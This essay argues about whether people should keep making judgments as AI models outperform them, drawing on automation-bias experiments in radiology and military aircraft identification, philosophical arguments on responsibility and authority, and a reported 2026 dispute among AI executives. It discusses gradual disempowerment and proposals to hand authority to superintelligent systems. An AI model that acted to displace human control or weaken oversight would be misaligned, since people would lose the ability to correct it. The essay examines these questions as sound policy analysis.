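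Automatic checking of answers doesn't easily explain some of the models' successes. In 2024, GPT-4 alone did about as well on questions about managing patients as doctors who could use it, although many of those questions had no answer that a program could check. Models learn a great deal by imitating what people write, and this can apparently bring them close to expert performance without automatic checks. Such checks are a more plausible explanation of how models surpass the people they learned from.

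The theory could also become circular if we call a task "checkable" only after a model has mastered it. No result could then disprove the theory, just as "judgment" can't be automated if it means whatever machines can't do yet. To avoid this, someone should estimate how hard a task is to check before seeing any scores, for instance by measuring how long two experts take to grade an answer and how often they agree.

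If the explanation is right, the line in premise 3 is in the wrong place. Scaling can keep improving performance on judgment tasks whose answers are easy to check, while perception tasks whose answers are hard to check may remain difficult. The line could also move, because a simulator or a good archive of past cases can make answers easier to check.

People also have trouble when their judgments are hard to check. Einhorn's pathologists, for instance, seldom learned how long their patients had lived. People's 77 percent score on TASTE measures how often they agreed with experts' opinions, not how often they picked the project we would have learned more from.

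## Who answers for a judgment, and whether they make it

If machines come to judge better than people, premise 3 fails, but it may still be true that people should keep judgment because someone must answer for it (premise 4). Defenders of premise 4 want a person they can hold responsible, a decision-maker with the authority to decide, and a way to undo mistakes. These aims justify different amounts of human involvement, and none clearly requires a person to decide every case.

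### Holding someone responsible

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of the responsibility argument in a 2007 paper, "Killer Robots". He starts from the principle that nobody may fight a war unless someone can take responsibility for the deaths in it. He imagines a weapon that chooses its own targets and bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that such mistakes could happen, and if the weapon learns from experience, they couldn't have predicted this one. The commander sent the weapon into battle but didn't choose the target. Blaming the weapon achieves nothing, because a machine can't suffer punishment. Sparrow concludes that we can't fairly blame anyone, and that using such weapons is therefore wrong.

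One reply to Sparrow is that the commander can accept responsibility in advance. If tests show that a weapon attacks the wrong target 5 times in 1,000, a commander who uses it has accepted that rate and can answer for it. Health officials do the same when they approve a vaccine that will seriously harm a few people they can't identify beforehand. Sparrow's argument is much stronger against a weapon whose errors nobody can predict than against one with a known error rate.

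His conclusion could also lead to more deaths. Suppose human crews attack the wrong target 20 times in 1,000. Keeping the crews would mean accepting 15 more wrongful attacks than the machine would make, so that someone can be blamed for each of the 20. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that the crucial question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, not who is responsible, and that governments should regulate how companies design such weapons.

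Sparrow's defenders can answer that holding someone responsible for an error rate means little to a family that wants to know why a missile hit their house. The lack of an explanation is a real loss, but I doubt many families would choose an explanation over a lower chance of being hit.

The argument therefore supports requiring someone with the power to withdraw a system to accept responsibility for it before using it, which is a weaker demand than Sparrow's.

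### The authority to decide

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund imagines replying to an expert who claims the right to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A brilliant lawyer can't sentence a defendant, even if the sentence would be better than the judge's, and neither can a brilliant machine. On this view, someone with the authority to decide owes reasons to the people who are sentenced, taxed or deported.

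But a legislature that gives authority to judges could presumably give some to a machine. Many countries already fine drivers on the evidence of a speed camera, with little human involvement unless the driver objects. Posner pointed out that human judges don't always give their real reasons either. The driver most needs a chance to contest the fine before someone who can cancel it. That requires a person at the appeal, though not necessarily at the first decision.

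Insisting that a human decide can harm the person it is meant to respect. If a machine wrongly rejected half as many asylum seekers as officials do, some people would face torture because a human had decided their case. Democracies accept harm of this kind, since voters sometimes choose worse governments than a panel of experts would. The harm is harder to defend when it falls on a few people who had no vote.

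This argument applies much better to courts than to clinics. A clinic doesn't exercise power over a patient by diagnosing her, since she can normally refuse treatment. If a woman would rather have the more accurate software read her mammogram, concerns about legitimacy give the clinic little reason to insist on a radiologist.

### Keeping mistakes correctable

A society might also have people keep making judgments so that it can change course later. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small improvements in AI, without any sudden takeover. People have some of that influence through voting and consumer choice, and some because a government that depends on their work and taxes has to pay some attention to them. Even if each replacement of a person by a better machine were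 sensible, the replacements together could leave people unable to reverse any of them.

Replacing many judges with copies of one model could also make errors harder to notice. Judges make different mistakes, and a higher court can compare their decisions, but the copies may all make the same mistake. If the appeal court uses that model too, nobody may notice.

People who can overrule a machine can overrule it wrongly. In 1988, the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification and shot the plane down, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

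A health service could, however, keep its software correctable without a veto over every output, by checking a sample of its decisions and keeping the power to switch it off. It would also need radiologists who could take over, which is hard to ensure without regular practice. *A Better Way to Think About AI* (Autor and Manyika, 2025) describes the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and pilots with little recent practice at flying by hand stalled an aircraft that could still fly. Correctability is therefore a good reason for people to keep doing some of the judging, if only for practice, even where machines do it better.

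### The dispute among AI companies

In November 2026, AI executives argued about these questions in public. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Their argument, which resembles the objection about lives, is that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They give the example of self-driving cars, saying that people should drive less if the cars are safer.

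Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, thinks many people in the industry expect a handover without wanting one. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said in a lecture (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

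Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He said Axios's reporting had confused letting AI govern society, which he opposes, with letting it complete a particular task from beginning to end. When the task is driving a car or designing a cancer drug, he said, giving AI more freedom is often desirable and "will save a lot of lives" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He also wants to slow or stop some uses, such as using AI to develop more powerful AI without enough supervision. Axios stood by its report.

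Amodei's distinction works well for the car and the drug but badly for sentencing a defendant or deciding who gets a disability benefit, because a system could complete these tasks from beginning to end, and they are also ways of governing people. If software decides every benefit claim, its decisions together largely determine the policy, whatever the legislature wrote.

Some of Amodei's earlier remarks come closer to premise 4. Mills quotes him as expecting "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", including some where people would make worse decisions than AI. But he has also said that in "life-critical" cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Together, these remarks suggest that he would accept some worse decisions to keep humans in control, but not if many people would die as a result.

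OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, suggests limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. That would avoid the hardest version of the problem, in which the machine is a far better judge than anyone supervising it. But even a machine only slightly better than a radiologist raises the question of whether the radiologist should make the final decision.

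All these companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and it is reasonable to ask whether Anthropic does the same.

### Following wrong advice

Every argument for premise 4 depends on premise 5, that the person who receives the report actually makes a judgment. An official who approves whatever the machine recommends can't explain the decision, hasn't really used their authority, and won't correct a mistake.

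*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard grade of how suspicious it looks that usually implies a next step. For each one, they saw a suggestion that supposedly came from AI. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

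| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 percent | 19.8 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 percent | 24.8 percent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 percent | 45.5 percent |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong. All three groups also rejected a correct suggestion about one time in five (left-hand column), so the radiologists trusted the supposed AI too much in some cases and too little in others.

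*Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the AI in the experiment was simulated, and real products are probably wrong less often than 12 times in 40. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers had no comparison with radiologists reading unaided, so the table doesn't show how many of the 12 cases the radiologists would have got wrong without the AI.

A smaller experiment on brain scans did include that comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in blood vessels in 20 cases, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The results show that false alarms can cause errors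 that inexperienced readers wouldn't otherwise make, but there were too few readers to show that experts are immune.

Cancers the AI misses may be more dangerous than its false alarms, because nothing prompts the radiologist to look again. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the share of cancers that readers found fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI had missed them. They also spent less time looking at the cancers. This suggests that the AI's output affected what they looked at as well as what they concluded, so their judgment was not a separate step after the machine's perception.

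### Under-using good advice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI model's probabilities and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The correct answers came from five chest specialists who had seen both the X-ray and the history.

The model was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Showing them its probabilities moved their own estimates closer to the model's, but didn't make them more accurate on average, because some improved and others got worse by roughly offsetting amounts. The clinical history reduced their average error by 4 percent. Autor and Manyika overstate the effect of the probabilities when they describe an earlier version of this study as showing that accuracy declined.

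The probabilities helped when the model was confident that nothing was wrong and did harm when it was uncertain. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source of evidence:

log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(radiologist's own odds) + 0.26 × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output is if the patient has the condition than if the patient doesn't. When the radiologist and the AI are independent sources, each should get a weight of 1. The radiologists gave their own opinion nearly full weight and the AI's evidence only about a quarter. They also treated the AI's output as an independent second opinion, although both relied on the same X-ray.

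A person can give a machine too little weight in general and still follow it when they shouldn't. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a condition, and a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 30 percent. The AI's estimate is 1 percent because of something the radiologist missed. Combining the two correctly would give about 4 percent, but the estimated weights give about 20 percent, so the radiologist adjusts far too little. Now suppose the AI's estimate is also 30 percent, because it detected the same faint shadow that worried the radiologist. This adds no new information, so the answer should stay at 30 percent, but the same weights raise the radiologist's estimate to about 40 percent.

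Autor and Manyika think the tool was partly to blame, because a radiologist who disagreed with it couldn't discuss the case as they would with a colleague. Better communication might help, but doctors in Goh and colleagues' trial could question GPT-4 as much as they liked and still did much worse than GPT-4 alone.

### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries relied on advice in a military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly too reluctant to follow its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among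 those who knew most. But few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about it correctly.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young people from the earlier survey who had attended university. The cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often. They also responded more to how well tested the adviser was supposed to be, switching 8.5 percent of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6 percent for one still in testing. The comparison group switched 11.7 and 11.4 percent of the time.

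The researchers think military education may explain the difference, but a simpler explanation may be that the cadets were better at the task. In the practice rounds, they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 percent, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has less reason to stick to their first answer. The cadets' response to testing also didn't help them in this experiment, because the researchers had chosen at random whether the advice was right. With a real system, that response would be sensible if the description of the testing was accurate.

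### Why people rely on machines badly

Checking reliable advice is rarely worth the time. If software is right 98 times in 100 and a proper check takes three minutes, a radiologist who checks everything spends two and a half hours per error found. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. As a system improves, its remaining mistakes can therefore become harder to catch.

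Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, note that an organisation's rules can also give authority to a machine's output. If a clerk has to justify departing from a credit score in writing but not following it, the clerk will follow it in most cases, as the banks that used SCHUFA's scores apparently did. People can also make the opposite error and give the output too little weight, because they can see their own evidence but usually not the machine's.

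How much the machine does also matters. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments on automation, Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that as machines took over more of the work, routine performance improved, but people coped worse when the automation failed and understood less of what was happening. These problems were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting decisions, the second and third stages of the four-stage model.

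This is some of the best evidence for dividing the work at all. But the four-stage model counts "this is probably cancer" as analysis, so the evidence supports a line between the diagnosis and the decision to call the woman back, rather than between seeing the spot and interpreting it. The experiments also predate today's AI, and a system that rarely fails could be worth using even if people handle its failures badly.

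### What might help

Having the person judge first stops the machine from shaping their first impression, but it doesn't seem to teach people how to combine two opinions. Everyone in the aircraft experiments judged first, and young members of the public still switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9 percent of the easier trials. Agarwal and colleagues had 35 of their radiologists assess 50 patients without AI and then with it, and report that their main findings hold across their different designs. Neither study set out to measure the benefit of judging first. Judging first does leave a record of what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer, so a hospital can find out whether its radiologists ever disagree with the software and which of them tends to be right.

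Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable, according to RSNA, the radiologists' society. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment saw probabilities and 50 practice examples, and still combined the evidence badly. The harm came from uncertain predictions, so a hospital might do better to hide those. A $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to the results, although a bonus is different from having to explain yourself to a patient. Warnings may not be enough either, since *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes chest X-ray research in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

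Limiting caseload would give people time to check. Operators choosing targets in Iran apparently lacked that time before strikes like the one in Minab. Horowitz and Kahn describe time pressure as a well-established cause of over-reliance. But none of these experiments tested a limit on caseload, and time alone doesn't seem to be enough. Agarwal and colleagues set no time limit, and their radiologists took nearly three minutes per patient.

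Another option is to split the cases, with the machine deciding some and people deciding the rest without its advice. The cardiologist Eric Topol and the computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the radiology experiment, have urged hospitals to consider such a division, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*. Agarwal and colleagues used their results to calculate the best split. When missing a disease is very harmful, people should take part in about half of the cases, mostly those where the AI is uncertain, and should usually work without it. The calculation suggests that this would produce fewer harmful errors than radiologists working alone and save about five dollars' worth of their time per patient. These estimates come from experimental data, not a trial in a working hospital.

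Splitting is probably the most promising way to improve accuracy, but it gives up human judgment in the cases that go to the machine. A hospital director can answer for the threshold that sends a scan to the software, but nobody has looked at that patient's scan and decided she was healthy. Radiologists would also stop seeing the easy cases, and might slowly lose their sense of what a normal scan looks like. The hospital could reduce both problems by mixing some of the software's cases, unmarked, into the radiologists' work. This would take back some of the time saved, but it would keep the radiologists in practice and reveal some of the software's mistakes.
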